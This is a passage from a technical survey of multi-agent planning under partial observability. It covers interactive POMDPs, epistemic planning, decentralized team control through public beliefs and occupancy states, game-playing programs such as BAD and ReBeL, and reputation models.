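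Over three decisions, the level-1 agent can also follow the peer's changing belief. After hearing a growl from the left and no creak, it puts the chance that the peer will listen next at 96.6%, while the rival still assumes 80%. It opens a door on its first move only if it is at least 97.1% sure where the tiger is, compared with 95.5% for the rival. If it hears a creak, it infers that the tiger has probably moved and that the peer, who now knows as little as it does, will not open a door for the next two steps. Two growls from the same side are then enough for it to open the opposite door, even if it started out believing the tiger was behind that door.

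### The cost of modelling a planner

To predict a peer, the agent has to solve the peer's planning problem once for every model it thinks possible. If it considers $M$ models at each of $l$ levels, that means solving on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs, or about 10,000 for 100 models and two levels. Solving a POMDP is PSPACE-hard in general.

The models also multiply as the agent plans ahead, because each observation the peer might receive gives it a different belief. The peer in the tiger problem has six possible observations, so ten models can become 2,160 after three steps.

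But many of these models lead to the same behaviour. A level-0 peer with three decisions left can hold any belief from 0 to 1, but Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's solution splits that range into seven intervals with one plan each. An agent can plan just as well by tracking only which interval the peer's belief is in. Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006) grouped models in this way to get a finite state space and used it to compute a complete optimal solution for the two-agent tiger problem.

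To group models, the planner has to solve them to find out which ones behave alike. Zeng and Doshi (2014) reduced this work in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*. Their planner solves a model only if its belief is not close to that of a model already solved, and updates only the models that will lead to new behaviour. It was about ten times faster than an earlier clustering method, for a similar loss of reward. They also grouped models that choose the same action at the present step. This leaves no more groups than the peer has actions, but the result is usually approximate because models in the same group may behave differently later.

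*Generalized and Bounded Policy Iteration for Finitely-Nested Interactive POMDPs* (Sonu and Doshi, 2012) replaced the peer's models with a finite controller, a small graph like the one that solves the single-agent tiger problem. The agent then needs a belief only over the environment and the peer's current node. The algorithm improves the controllers from the lowest level upwards without letting them grow. The table compares it with an earlier point-based method on the tiger problem.

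| Level | Controllers: average reward | Time (seconds) | Point-based: average reward | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.34 | 69 | 5.34 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 12.48 | 1,109 | 3.15 | 696 |
| 3 | 13.00 | 3,533 | – | – |
| 4 | 13.22 | 3,232 | – | – |

The second level adds 1.14 to the reward, the third 0.52 and the fourth 0.22. The method can get stuck on a controller that no small change improves, so it doesn't guarantee the best plan. On a larger problem, in which a drone hunts a fugitive on a 5×5 grid, level 1 took over two hours, and Sonu and Doshi did not try deeper levels.

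### Crowds

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of peers. Often, though, it matters only how many peers take each action, not which ones. Twenty drivers with four choices each have about 1.1 trillion joint actions but only 1,771 possible sets of counts. Sonu, Chen and Doshi (2017), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning under Anonymity in Agent Populations*, used such counts and also ignored actions that make no difference in a given situation, such as a car turning away from the junction the planner wants to clear.

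On a traffic problem with five vehicles and three decisions, these changes cut planning time from 26,970 seconds to 13 without changing the value of the plan. The original method was impractical with more than five peers. When it also used bounds to discard inferior actions, the new method took just under six hours to plan four decisions ahead for police facing 2,000 protesters.

The police in this problem reason at level 1, meaning that they model each protester as a planner who treats everyone else as noise. The result therefore shows that I-POMDPs can handle large crowds, but not that they can handle crowds whose members try to outguess the police.

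### Infinite nesting without a level 0

Sometimes nested beliefs can be modeled without limiting their depth. *Multi-Agent Filtering with Infinitely Nested Beliefs* (Zettlemoyer, Milch and Kaelbling, 2008) considers agents that all know one another's policies. Every agent's beliefs, including beliefs about other agents' beliefs, then follow from one shared description of the world.

Their method lists the possible courses of events so far and the histories each agent may have seen. It stores the probability of each history given each course of events, and of each course of events given each history. From these two tables it can compute any agent's beliefs at any depth, but it does so only when a policy depends on them. The lists would grow exponentially, so the method drops whatever everyone knows to be impossible and merges histories that lead to the same beliefs. It starts new lists when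 all the agents come to agree on the probability of each state.

They tested it on a tiger problem in which one agent can hear the tiger but not open doors, while the other can open doors but hears only the first agent's signals. Each update was exact and took a fraction of a second, however long the game had lasted. On a harder task, in which two robots push boxes, exact updates became too slow after five steps, so the program had to discard unlikely histories.

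The method updates beliefs but does not choose actions, and it needs the policies in advance. An I-POMDP agent must predict what its peer will do, which takes most of its computation. In the 2010s, planners for teams combined the two approaches by planning over a public belief, which every agent can compute.

### How many levels people use

An agent that deals with people needs to know how deeply they reason about each other. A common test is a guessing game in which players pick numbers from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects random picks, averaging 50, should choose about 33. One who expects others to reason that far should choose about 22. Repeating this step endlessly leads to 0. When Rosemarie Nagel ran the game in the 1990s, first-round choices averaged about 37, with clusters near 33 and 22. In 2004, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan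 Chong fitted a model of such steps to many games and found that an average of 1.5 steps described the data well.

In 2002, Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang published experiments on games with several moves. Most players began by assuming that their opponent would not look ahead, and only gradually learned otherwise. Adam Goodie, Prashant Doshi and Diana Young later found deeper reasoning in simple games where one player's gain was the other's loss, so people's depth of reasoning isn't fixed.

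These experiments can't easily separate how deeply people can reason from how deeply they expect others to. Someone who picks 33 may be able to work out that the equilibrium is 0 but doubt that anyone else will play it. An I-POMDP can represent the difference, since a level-2 agent may believe that its peer is at level 0. Andreas Hula, Read Montague and Peter Dayan used I-POMDPs in 2015 to analyse a repeated game of trust. Their model separates how deeply a player's beliefs are nested from how many rounds ahead the player plans and how much they dislike unequal outcomes.

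In economics, *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information* (Kets, 2014) generalised Harsanyi's types to players whose beliefs about beliefs stop at some finite depth.

### Messages as actions

A message usually leaves the physical world as it was and changes only what the listener believes. In an I-POMDP the listener's belief is part of the state, so a planner can value a message as it values any other action. Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, worked this out in the communicative I-POMDP. If $\mu$ is the message the agent sends, $\nu$ the one it receives and $R(b,a,\mu)$ the expected immediate reward, then

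$$V_k(b)=\max_{a,\mu}\Big(R(b,a,\mu)+\sum_{o,\nu}P(o,\nu\mid b,a)\,V_{k-1}\big(\tau(b,a,\mu,o,\nu)\big)\Big)$$

The listener doesn't have to trust what it hears. It estimates how likely a speaker with each possible belief and set of rewards would be to send that message, assuming that speakers tend to choose what serves them best, and then applies Bayes' rule. A friend's message is evidence about the world, but the listener may learn more from a rival's message about what the rival wants it to do.

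Gmytrasiewicz's example is a cooperative tiger problem in which growls are accurate only 60% of the time. Two partners listen, and from the second step on, each tells the other its current belief. The table covers one agent in the case where every growl comes from the left and both partners are truthful.

| Step | Own growls | Partner's growls, from messages | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Belief without messages |
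|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

At step 5 the agent opens the right-hand door. Without messages it would not reach a belief of 0.94 until step 8. It also learns from the messages that its partner is unlikely to open the other door, which would penalize them both by 100.

At step 4 the partner reports a belief of 0.77, which already takes into account the first growl the agent heard. An agent that treated the report as new evidence would count that growl twice. The Bayesian agent avoids this because it has tracked how its partner reached 0.77.

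The example covers a single lucky sequence between partners who share the same rewards, so neither has a reason to lie. Gmytrasiewicz left deception to later work. A level-0 listener also needs its own rule for handling messages, because it has no model of the speaker with which to judge them. It moves its belief towards the content of any message, which makes it easy to fool.

### Planning with knowledge instead of probabilities

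Logicians plan over what agents know using dynamic epistemic logic, which represents the situation as a set of possible worlds, with links between worlds that a given agent cannot tell apart. An agent knows a fact if it is true in every world that the agent cannot tell from the real one. Actions and announcements remove worlds, add worlds or change the links.

Gmytrasiewicz illustrates this with a well-known puzzle. Cheryl's birthday is one of ten dates: May 15, 16 or 19, June 17 or 18, July 14 or 16, or August 14, 15 or 17. She tells Albert the month and Bernard the day. Each date is a possible world. Albert can't tell apart dates in the same month, and Bernard can't tell apart dates with the same day.

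| Statement | Dates left |
|---|---|
| Albert: I don't know the date, and I know that Bernard doesn't either | July 14, July 16, August 14, August 15, August 17 |
| Bernard: I didn't know, but now I do | July 16, August 15, August 17 |
| Albert: Now I know too | July 16 |

Albert's first statement rules out May and June, because Bernard would have known the date at once if the day were 18 or 19. The ten dates and the links between them represent everything Albert knows about what Bernard knows about Albert, and so on to any depth. Like a list of types, they need no level 0.

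In epistemic planning, a planner starts from such a model and looks for a series of actions that makes a goal true. The goal can be about knowledge, for example that Ann knows which box holds the prize and Bob doesn't know that she knows. Epistemic planning uses goals instead of rewards, so in the basic version every plan that reaches the goal is equally good. Gmytrasiewicz describes the communicative I-POMDP as a decision-theoretic version of this kind of planning.

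Growls in the tiger problem never make an agent certain where the tiger is, so a logical planner whose goal was to know its location would listen forever. A planner over beliefs opens a door once the odds are good enough. The logical approach is better suited to problems where observations can make an agent certain, such as finding out who saw a message or who holds a key.

In 2011 Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen proved that epistemic planning is decidable for a single agent but undecidable for several, meaning that no algorithm can always tell whether a plan exists. Each action can multiply the number of possible worlds in the model. If the agents are unsure which of three events took place, ten worlds can become 30, then 90, and so on without limit, which gives the model room to simulate any computer program. In 2013 Guillaume Aucher and Bolander showed that the problem is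 undecidable even with two agents and actions that change only what the agents know. It becomes decidable if the conditions for each action mention only facts about the world and not what anyone knows. Limiting the length of the plan also makes it decidable, as a finite horizon does for POMDPs.

Even when a plan exists, finding it can take a long time. The usual rules of thumb for guiding a search are designed for states that are lists of facts, and they don't work for states that are graphs of possible worlds. In 2025 Giovanni Briglia, Francesco Fabiano and Stefano Mariani trained a graph neural network on problems that a planner had already solved, so that it could estimate how far a state is from the goal. Searching the most promising states first let their planner handle larger problems than standard methods could. The estimate only helps find plans faster, and a search for a plan that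 doesn't exist may still never end.

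## The 2010s: shared information as the state for teams and games

The planners in the last section gave each agent its own beliefs about its peers. A team can do better because its members can agree on a plan before they start. But once they separate, they see different things, and none of them can plan over its own belief alone. The proof that a belief contains everything needed to choose well applies to a single agent that remembers its whole history. In a team, each member's best action also depends on the rules the others follow and on observations that only the others have.

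### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 how much difference this makes. His problem has linear dynamics, normal noise and quadratic costs, and with a single controller, such problems have a simple linear solution. Lu and Li (2026) describe it as follows in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*. A position $x_0$ is initially normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. The first controller sees $x_0$ exactly and moves it to $x_1$, at a cost of $k^2(x_1-x_0)^2$. The second controller sees only $y$, which is $x_1$ plus noise of variance one, and tries to bring the position back to zero. The square of the remaining distance from zero is added to the cost, so the second controller is in effect estimating $x_1$.

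If the second controller could also see $x_0$, the first could do nothing and the total cost would be zero. Witsenhausen's example has $\sigma=5$ and $k=0.2$.

| First controller's rule | Cost of moving | Cost of the remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the position alone | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Best linear rule (multiply by 0.96) | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Move to 5 if positive, to −5 if negative | 0.404 | under 0.001 | 0.404 |

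The last rule uses the position as a message. The second controller can easily tell 5 from −5 through the noise, so it removes almost all of the remaining cost. Other nonlinear rules do better, and by 2001 a numerical search had found one with a cost of about 0.167.

The second controller cannot interpret its reading without knowing the first controller's rule. A reading of 3 means that the position is probably near 2.9 if the first controller leaves the position alone, but almost certainly 5 if it uses the two-point rule. In a POMDP with one agent, the belief update does not depend on the policy.

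The controllers also cannot find the good solution by taking turns improving their rules. If the first uses the best linear rule, the second's best reply is linear, and the first's best reply to that is its original rule. Neither controller can then lower the cost below 0.960 by changing only its own rule.

Lu and Li found exactly when linear rules are optimal. If $\sigma$ is at most half the standard deviation of the sensor noise, they are optimal for every $k$. For larger $\sigma$, they are optimal only if the penalty on moving is large enough, which at $\sigma=5$ means a $k$ of at least 1.98. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, had found the same kind of split numerically. Lu and Li also proved that when $k$ is below the threshold, no finite formula built from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms gives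 an optimal rule for the first controller. Simple rules may still come very close to optimal.

The effect does not depend on normally distributed noise. In *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, Grover and Sahai (2010) considered one version with bounded noise and another in which an adversary chooses the disturbances. In both, rules that move the position to one of a fixed set of points can beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor. Grover and Sahai also argue that the main difficulty remains even if the controllers have a separate channel for messages.

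### Team planning provably takes more than polynomial time

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a 2000 conference paper that went online in 2013, studied a general model of team planning called the decentralized POMDP (DEC-POMDP). In this model, several agents share one reward, but each receives its own observations and chooses its own actions. They proved that planning for two or more agents over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete. NEXP is like NP, but it allows exponentially long solutions and exponential time to check them.

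The proof starts from a tiling puzzle. The input gives the tile types, which types may sit side by side or one above the other, the type for the top-left corner, and the width $n$ of a square grid. The question is whether tiles of these types can fill the grid while following the rules. A short input can describe a very large grid because writing $n$ takes only about $\log n$ digits.

Bernstein and colleagues turn the puzzle into a game for two agents:

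1. Chance picks two cells of the grid at random, one binary digit at a time.
2. One agent sees only the digits of the first cell, and the other sees only the digits of the second.
3. Each agent names a tile for its cell.
4. The team receives −1 if the answers break a rule and 0 otherwise. Naming different tiles for the same cell breaks a rule.

For example, a two-by-two grid might require a white tile in the top-left corner. Neighbours in a row must differ in colour, and the only pair allowed in a column is white above white. The top-right tile must then be black, so nothing can go beneath it and no tiling exists. An agent that saw both cells would never lose, because it could pick compatible tiles for each pair. Two agents who each see one cell must decide in advance on a tile for every cell, and their best plan loses for one of the 16 possible pairs.

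So the agents can avoid losing only if a complete tiling exists. With $n=1{,}024$, the game lasts 40 steps, and its small state records the latest digit, the number of digits so far and whether the cells could still be equal, adjacent or in the corner. But each agent's plan needs more than a million entries.

The conclusion that POMDPs have no fast planner assumes that P ≠ PSPACE, but for teams the same conclusion needs no assumption. Theorists proved in the 1960s that some problems can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time. NEXP contains those problems, and a polynomial-time planner for teams could be used to solve them in polynomial time, so no such planner can exist. Most theorists expect that even exponential time is not enough for planning in teams, but nobody has proved that.

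Combining the agents' observations does not help if they cannot do it while acting. Bernstein and colleagues add a third agent who sees the state but has only one action. The team's combined observations then reveal the state, but the problem is as hard as before. In the 2002 journal version, they and Robert Givan proved the same for two agents.

Planning is easier when each agent's actions affect only its own part of the state and its own observations. The complexity then falls from NEXP to NP, and *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) shows that the agents don't need to remember their histories.

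### A coordinator who sees what everyone sees

Many teams share some of their information. Drones may exchange logs every minute, for example, and card players all see the face-up cards. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, used this shared information to turn the team's problem into a single-agent problem. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the shared information. The coordinator gives each agent a prescription instead of an action. A prescription is a rule for what to do given each thing the agent might privately know.

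Suppose two workers look after a machine that has a fault half the time. Both see a warning light that is right 80% of the time. Each also has a private sensor that beeps with probability 0.8 if there is a fault and 0.2 if there is not. Each worker must then go to the machine or stay, without talking to the other. The team earns 10 if there is a fault and at least one worker goes, and it loses 3 for each trip.

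A red light raises the probability of a fault to 0.8 and a green light lowers it to 0.2. For each light, the table gives the expected reward of some of the 16 pairs of prescriptions, including the best pair.

| Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Red light | Green light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Go | Stay | **5.00** | −1.00 |
| Go if the sensor beeps | Stay | 4.36 | **0.64** |
| Go if the sensor beeps | Go if the sensor beeps | 3.60 | 0 |
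| Go | Go | 2.00 | −4.00 |

The second entry in the third row, for example, is $10\times 0.2\times 0.8-3\times 0.32$, where 0.32 is the chance of a beep. The coordinator should send worker 1 if the light is red, and tell worker 1 to follow its sensor if the light is green. This plan averages 2.82. If each worker considered only its own belief, it would go whenever a fault was more than 30% likely, and the two would average 1.00. When the light is red and both sensors beep, each worker is 94% sure that there is a fault, but only worker 1 should go.

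Without the coordinator, a planner would compare pairs of complete strategies. Each worker can face four combinations of light and sensor, so each has 16 strategies, and there are 256 pairs. The coordinator compares 16 pairs for each light, or 32 in all. Nayyar and colleagues give the same count for their own two-agent example.

### The coordinator's Bellman equation

Over several steps, the coordinator faces a POMDP. Its hidden state consists of the environment's state $x$ and the agents' private information $p_1$ and $p_2$. Its action is a pair of prescriptions $g_1$ and $g_2$, and its observation $z$ is whatever becomes common knowledge after the agents act. The problem is a POMDP because the hidden state and the prescriptions determine the agents' actions, $g_1(p_1)$ and $g_2(p_2)$, and therefore the expected reward and the probabilities of the next hidden state and of $z$.

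The coordinator's belief $\pi(x,p_1,p_2)$ is the public belief, the distribution that an observer would hold who sees only what all the agents see and knows their strategies. It is a sufficient statistic for the coordinator by the earlier proof. If $\tau$ is the usual update, then

$$V_k(\pi)=\max_{g_1,g_2}\Big(\sum_{x,p_1,p_2}\pi(x,p_1,p_2)\,R\big(x,g_1(p_1),g_2(p_2)\big)+\sum_z P(z\mid\pi,g_1,g_2)\,V_{k-1}\big(\tau(\pi,g_1,g_2,z)\big)\Big)$$

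Nayyar and colleagues show that this solves the original problem by matching team strategies with coordinator plans. An agent's strategy is a rule that takes common and private information and returns an action. Fixing the common information leaves a rule from private information to actions, which is a prescription. So every team strategy corresponds to a coordinator plan that leads to the same actions in every situation, and vice versa. The coordinator does not need to exist, because each agent sees the common information and can use it to compute the public belief and look up its own prescription.

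In this equation, an action's value also includes the benefit of what a partner learns from it. Suppose one of two pumps is broken, with equal probability, and only worker 1 knows which. Worker 1 can walk to the left pump, which reduces the team's reward by 1, or stay put. Worker 2 sees this choice, then visits one pump, and the team receives 10 if that pump is the broken one. If worker 1 always stays, worker 2 has to guess and the team's expected reward is 5. If worker 1 walks only when the left pump is broken, worker 2 always knows where to go and the expected reward is 9.5. Walking does nothing to the pump, and staying is just as informative, because worker 1 would have walked if the left pump were broken.

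This approach does not avoid the problem's NEXP complexity. If the agents share nothing, their private histories grow at every step. Five observations with two possible values each give 32 possible histories, so an agent with three actions has $3^{32}$ possible prescriptions, about 1.9 quadrillion. The approach works best when agents share their information soon or need to remember little private information. Nayyar and colleagues cover teams that share everything after a fixed delay, share at regular intervals, or share only their actions.

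### Occupancy states

A planner that prepares the whole team's strategy in advance can use a similar state. It sees none of the observations, but it can use the rules it has chosen so far to calculate the probability of each combination of hidden state and private histories. *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024) defines this distribution as the occupancy state and stresses that the players generally cannot see it during play. When the agents have no common information, the occupancy state is the coordinator's belief.

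In the two-agent tiger problem, the occupancy state has eight entries after each agent has heard one growl. One entry is the 36% chance that the tiger is on the left and both agents heard it there. After each agent has heard ten growls, the occupancy state has about 2.1 million entries.

Let $\eta(x,h)$ be the occupancy state, where $h$ contains every agent's history, and let $g$ give an action for each agent and history. The Bellman equation is

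$$V_k(\eta)=\max_g\Big(\sum_{x,h}\eta(x,h)\,R(x,g(h))+V_{k-1}(\eta_g)\Big)$$

where $\eta_g$ is the next occupancy state. There is no average over observations, because the planner receives none and the next occupancy state follows with certainty from the present one.

For teams, this value function is the upper envelope of finitely many linear functions, as Sondik had found for POMDPs. Dibangoye and colleagues proved this and published it in full in 2016. This structure lets a planner reuse point-based methods. Cunha, Castellini and colleagues (2023), in *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs*, gave a simpler proof. They also treated the planner as a trusted third party planning for players with different interests, which turns the game into one whose states are occupancy states. They proved that the value of this game is convex in a suitable representation, both when the players are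 opponents and when one commits to a strategy before the other.

Occupancy states can be much smaller than the full list of histories. *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* notes that they reduce to ordinary beliefs if all actions and observations are public or only one side lacks information. *Decentralized Transmission Policies for Energy Harvesting Devices* (2016) plans when battery-powered devices should transmit, using an occupancy state that is just a distribution over their battery levels.

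Choosing every agent's rule at once takes the most computation. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) lets the planner choose one agent's rule at a time, with a separate occupancy state for each turn. It proves that the best plan in this form is also optimal for the original problem. The planner makes more choices this way, but each has far fewer options.

*Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (2024) considers agents in a chain, in which each knows everything the one before it knows and possibly more. The value of an agent's action is then an average over what the next agent may know, assuming the next agent makes its best choice. In the two-worker example, suppose worker 2 could also hear worker 1's sensor. Worker 1 should then always stay, and worker 2 should go if a fault is more than 30% likely given both sensors. The team's average rises from 2.82 to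 2.98, the most it could earn if both workers heard everything.

### Hanabi

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, is a much larger test of these ideas. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can communicate only through a limited supply of hints about colour or number. Good players learn as much from a partner's choice of hint as from its content.

*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced BAD, a program built on the common-information approach. A neural network acts as the coordinator. It takes the public belief about the cards and produces a prescription for the player whose turn it is. After that player acts, every player rules out the hands for which the prescription would have given a different action. The new belief therefore depends on what the player would have done with other cards, as it did with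 the two pumps.

An exact version would be far too large, so BAD makes several approximations. It chooses the action for each possible private observation separately, stores a separate distribution for each card as if the cards were independent, and updates the belief by sampling. All the players use the same random seed, so they always arrive at the same prescription.

With two players, BAD averaged 24.17 points out of 25, about nine more than earlier learning programs and close to the 24.9 that players can score if they cheat by looking at their own cards. Later programs have beaten this record. Interpreting the partner's choices left 40% less uncertainty about the hands than taking the hints literally did.

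BAD's players know each other's strategy exactly. A person who joined the game would follow other conventions, so the program would misinterpret their hints.

### Poker and the value of a public belief

In poker the players are opponents, so no coordinator can choose for both, but a public belief can still serve as the state of the game. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains this with a simple card game in which each player holds one private card from a 52-card deck and can fold, call or raise.

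Suppose only a referee sees the players' cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the real card. Everyone hears the announcement, so everyone can update the same belief about both cards. This version has no private information. Its state is the public history and 104 probabilities, and each move is a list of 156 probabilities. Brown and colleagues point out that it is strategically identical to the original game, provided the players' strategies are common knowledge.

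Search programs for chess and Go look a few moves ahead and estimate the value of each position they reach. In games with hidden information this fails, because a sequence of actions has no fixed value. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which a win counts double if either player chose Scissors. Player 1 chooses first, and player 2 then chooses without seeing player 1's choice. The best strategy for both is to choose Rock 40% of the time, Paper 40% and Scissors 20%.

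When both play this way, every choice by player 1 is worth exactly 0. A one-move search that puts 0 on all three choices has no reason to prefer the right mixture to always choosing Rock. But the value of a public belief does distinguish them, because player 2 can reply to the whole mixture:

| Player 1's odds of Rock, Paper, Scissors | Player 2's best reply | Value to player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | Paper | −1 |
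| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | Rock | −⅓ |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Rock or Paper | −0.1 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Any | 0 |

A similar failure can occur on player 2's turn. The usual algorithms only approach the equilibrium, so a program might calculate that player 1 chooses Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities of 0.401, 0.400 and 0.199. The best reply to those probabilities is to play Paper every time. An opponent who knew how the program worked could choose Scissors every time and win 2 points a round. Poker programs had used such "unsafe" search for some or all of their decisions, because the known remedies added constraints that made the programs play worse.

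Brown and colleagues' program, ReBeL, stops its search at a random iteration and acts on the beliefs from that iteration. Any single choice may be extreme, but the choices average out to the equilibrium. Brown and colleagues prove that, if the network for valuing public beliefs is accurate, this keeps the program close to an equilibrium in any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, even when it doesn't know the opponent's strategy.

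DeepStack used such a network in 2017, when it beat professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over about 44,000 hands. Its developers trained the network on random situations, including random beliefs, and relied on expert poker knowledge to make this work. ReBeL instead learns from the public beliefs that arise in self-play, much as point-based planners concentrate on reachable beliefs. In a simplified version of hold'em, a network trained on random beliefs without expert knowledge learned nothing useful, while one trained through self-play came close to an equilibrium.

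In the full game, ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading professional, by 165 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69. It also beat two earlier champion programs, by 45 and 9 thousandths. It took less than two seconds per hand, but generating its training data used up to 128 machines with eight graphics processors each.

ReBeL's network needs an input for every private situation a player might be in. Hold'em has only 1,326 possible two-card hands, but in Recon Chess, where players see little of each other's pieces, there are far too many possible situations for such a network.

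### Players with partly opposed interests

Outside teams and zero-sum games, players have private reasons to depart from any common plan. Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, studied games in which each player sees everyone's actions but only their own "type", such as their cost of producing energy. They looked for equilibria in which each player acts on their own current type and the public belief about types.

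The coordinator's equation does not work here. A coordinator can choose any prescription and update the belief accordingly, but a selfish player follows a prescription only if doing so is in their interest. That depends on how the others will interpret the player's action, which depends on the prescription they think the player is following. The prescription must therefore be a best reply to beliefs that assume the player is following it.

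Vasal and colleagues solve this circular condition for every possible public belief, working backwards from the last step. They then work forwards from the starting belief to find the strategies and beliefs that arise. The method finds only equilibria of this kind, and each step is harder than taking a maximum. In their example, players decide whether to contribute to a public good, and their contributions reveal something about their types.

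### Racing cars with one shared belief

Robots often need to plan much faster. In *Stochastic Dynamic Games in Belief Space*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) assume that each robot's belief about another matches the other's belief about itself. All the robots then share one belief, which they approximate with a normal distribution. The planner looks for an equilibrium near a nominal path by solving a quadratic game at each step. Its running time grows linearly with the horizon but with the seventh power of the number of agents, so doubling the number of agents multiplies it by 128.

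Schwarting and colleagues tested the planner in simulated races between two cars on a track where some zones gave better position readings. The faster car started behind and had to overtake. One comparison planner predicted that the other car would keep taking its current action. Another took the game into account but treated uncertainty as constant.

| Planner in the faster car | Planner in the slower car | Races the faster car won |
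|---|---|---|
| Full | No game reasoning | 82% |
| No game reasoning | Full | 64% |
| Full | No planning over beliefs | 77% |
| No planning over beliefs | Full | 63% |

Over both starting positions, the full planner won 59% of its races against the rival without game reasoning, 44% more than that rival won. Against the rival without belief planning, it won 57% of races, 34% more than that rival (33% in the detailed results). The rival without belief planning also collided nearly ten times as often as the full planner. The full planner overtook by driving through the zones with better readings, where it needed a smaller safety margin.

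The cars' real beliefs differed because each ran its own planner on its own noisy readings. The results show that assuming a shared belief can be useful even when the assumption is false. They don't show how much performance is lost, because Schwarting and colleagues did not race their planner against one that tracks separate beliefs. A planner with one shared belief can push another agent into the light to see it better, but it cannot represent a rival that is mistaken about the planner's position, so it cannot plan a deception.

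Krusniak, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games*, drop the shared belief and plan from what is effectively an occupancy state. Their planner keeps a large sample of possible states and the recent observations each player might have made. It looks for rules that are best replies to each other, and each robot then applies its own rule to its actual observations. Because opponents don't know a robot's private readings, the planner ignores these readings in most of the sample. It conditions about a tenth of the sample on them to keep the sample from drifting too far from reality.

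They tested it on a simulated chase between two drones with limited fields of view. Each drone used either the full "active" planner or a "passive" one that, like open-loop feedback, ignored future observations. The table gives the pursuer's average cost, which increases with the distance between the drones.

| | Passive pursuer | Active pursuer |
|---|---|---|
| Passive evader | 12.6 | 10.0 |
| Active evader | 14.0 | 13.0 |

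Active planning helped both sides, but each figure comes from only 20 runs and has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.9. The gain was clearer in a warehouse task, where a robot first visited a station to learn another robot's location and then chose the job farther from that robot. When Krusniak and colleagues added obstacles to the chase, the active evader did worse than the passive one. They suspect that good hiding requires a longer memory than the six steps they allowed.

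Two robots that plan separately may also settle on different equilibria. For example, the pursuer may expect the evader to turn right while the evader plans to turn left. Solving the game several times from different starting points reduced this problem. At the reported speeds, planning one move for two drones takes about 17 seconds, which is far too long for a real chase.

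## 2018 to 2020: reputation and estimated action distributions in the state

The planners in the last section relied on something the agents had in common, such as public information or known strategies, which traders in an open market may lack. A seller may also refuse a buyer with a bad reputation, so a buyer who plans ahead has to consider what others think of it. An interactive POMDP can represent this, but the buyer would have to solve every seller's planning problem.

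Rens, Nayak and Meyer (2018), in *Maximizing Expected Impact in an Agent Reputation Network*, proposed a simpler model called RepNet-POMDP. The agent keeps an action distribution for each peer in each state, and a number for each agent's opinion of each other agent. It never works out its peers' plans. Some actions target a particular agent, and their results depend on the acting agent's reputation. For example, an offer to trade might succeed with probability 0.1 if the trader's reputation is −0.6, and with probability 0.9 if it is 0.6.

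Rens and colleagues gave a planning algorithm for this model but called it "highly intractable". By their formula, planning takes $|A||G|(|A|+|G|)$ times as many operations as in an ordinary POMDP, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|G|$ is the number of agents. (Their summary of the formula omits one factor of $|G|$.) With four agents and five actions, planning takes 180 times as many operations, and the number also grows exponentially with the horizon, as it does in an ordinary POMDP.

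Maoujoud and Rens (2020), in *Reputation-driven Decision-making in Networks of Stochastic Agents*, also found mathematical inconsistencies in the model. They fixed these and simplified the model by letting every agent see the state of the environment. In their version, RepNet-MDP, an agent is uncertain only about the other agents.

### Image and reputation

The image $Img(h,i)$ is the planner's estimate of what agent $i$ thinks of agent $h$, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is a nested belief reduced to a single number. An agent's reputation is an average of its images, in which the planner $g$ weights each opinion by its own opinion of the agent who holds it:

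$$REP(h)=\frac{1}{|G'|}\sum_{i\in G'}Img(h,i)\times Img(i,g)$$

Here $G'$ contains all the agents, but the planner excludes itself when computing its own reputation. Every agent's image of itself is 1.

Suppose A thinks fairly well of C (0.4), while B thinks badly of C (−0.6). If A's image of B is 0.5, C's reputation with A is $(0.4+0.4-0.3)/3=0.17$. The 0.4 appears twice, once as A's own opinion of C and once as C's opinion of itself, weighted by A's opinion of C. If A's image of B is −0.5 instead, C's reputation rises to 0.37, because the formula counts a distrusted agent's dislike in C's favor. Reversing B's opinion this way makes sense if B is lying, but if B is merely careless, A should ignore it.

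When there are only two agents, the formula makes the planner's own reputation the product of the two images. If A and B each have an image of −0.5 of the other, A's reputation is 0.25, the same as if both images were 0.5.

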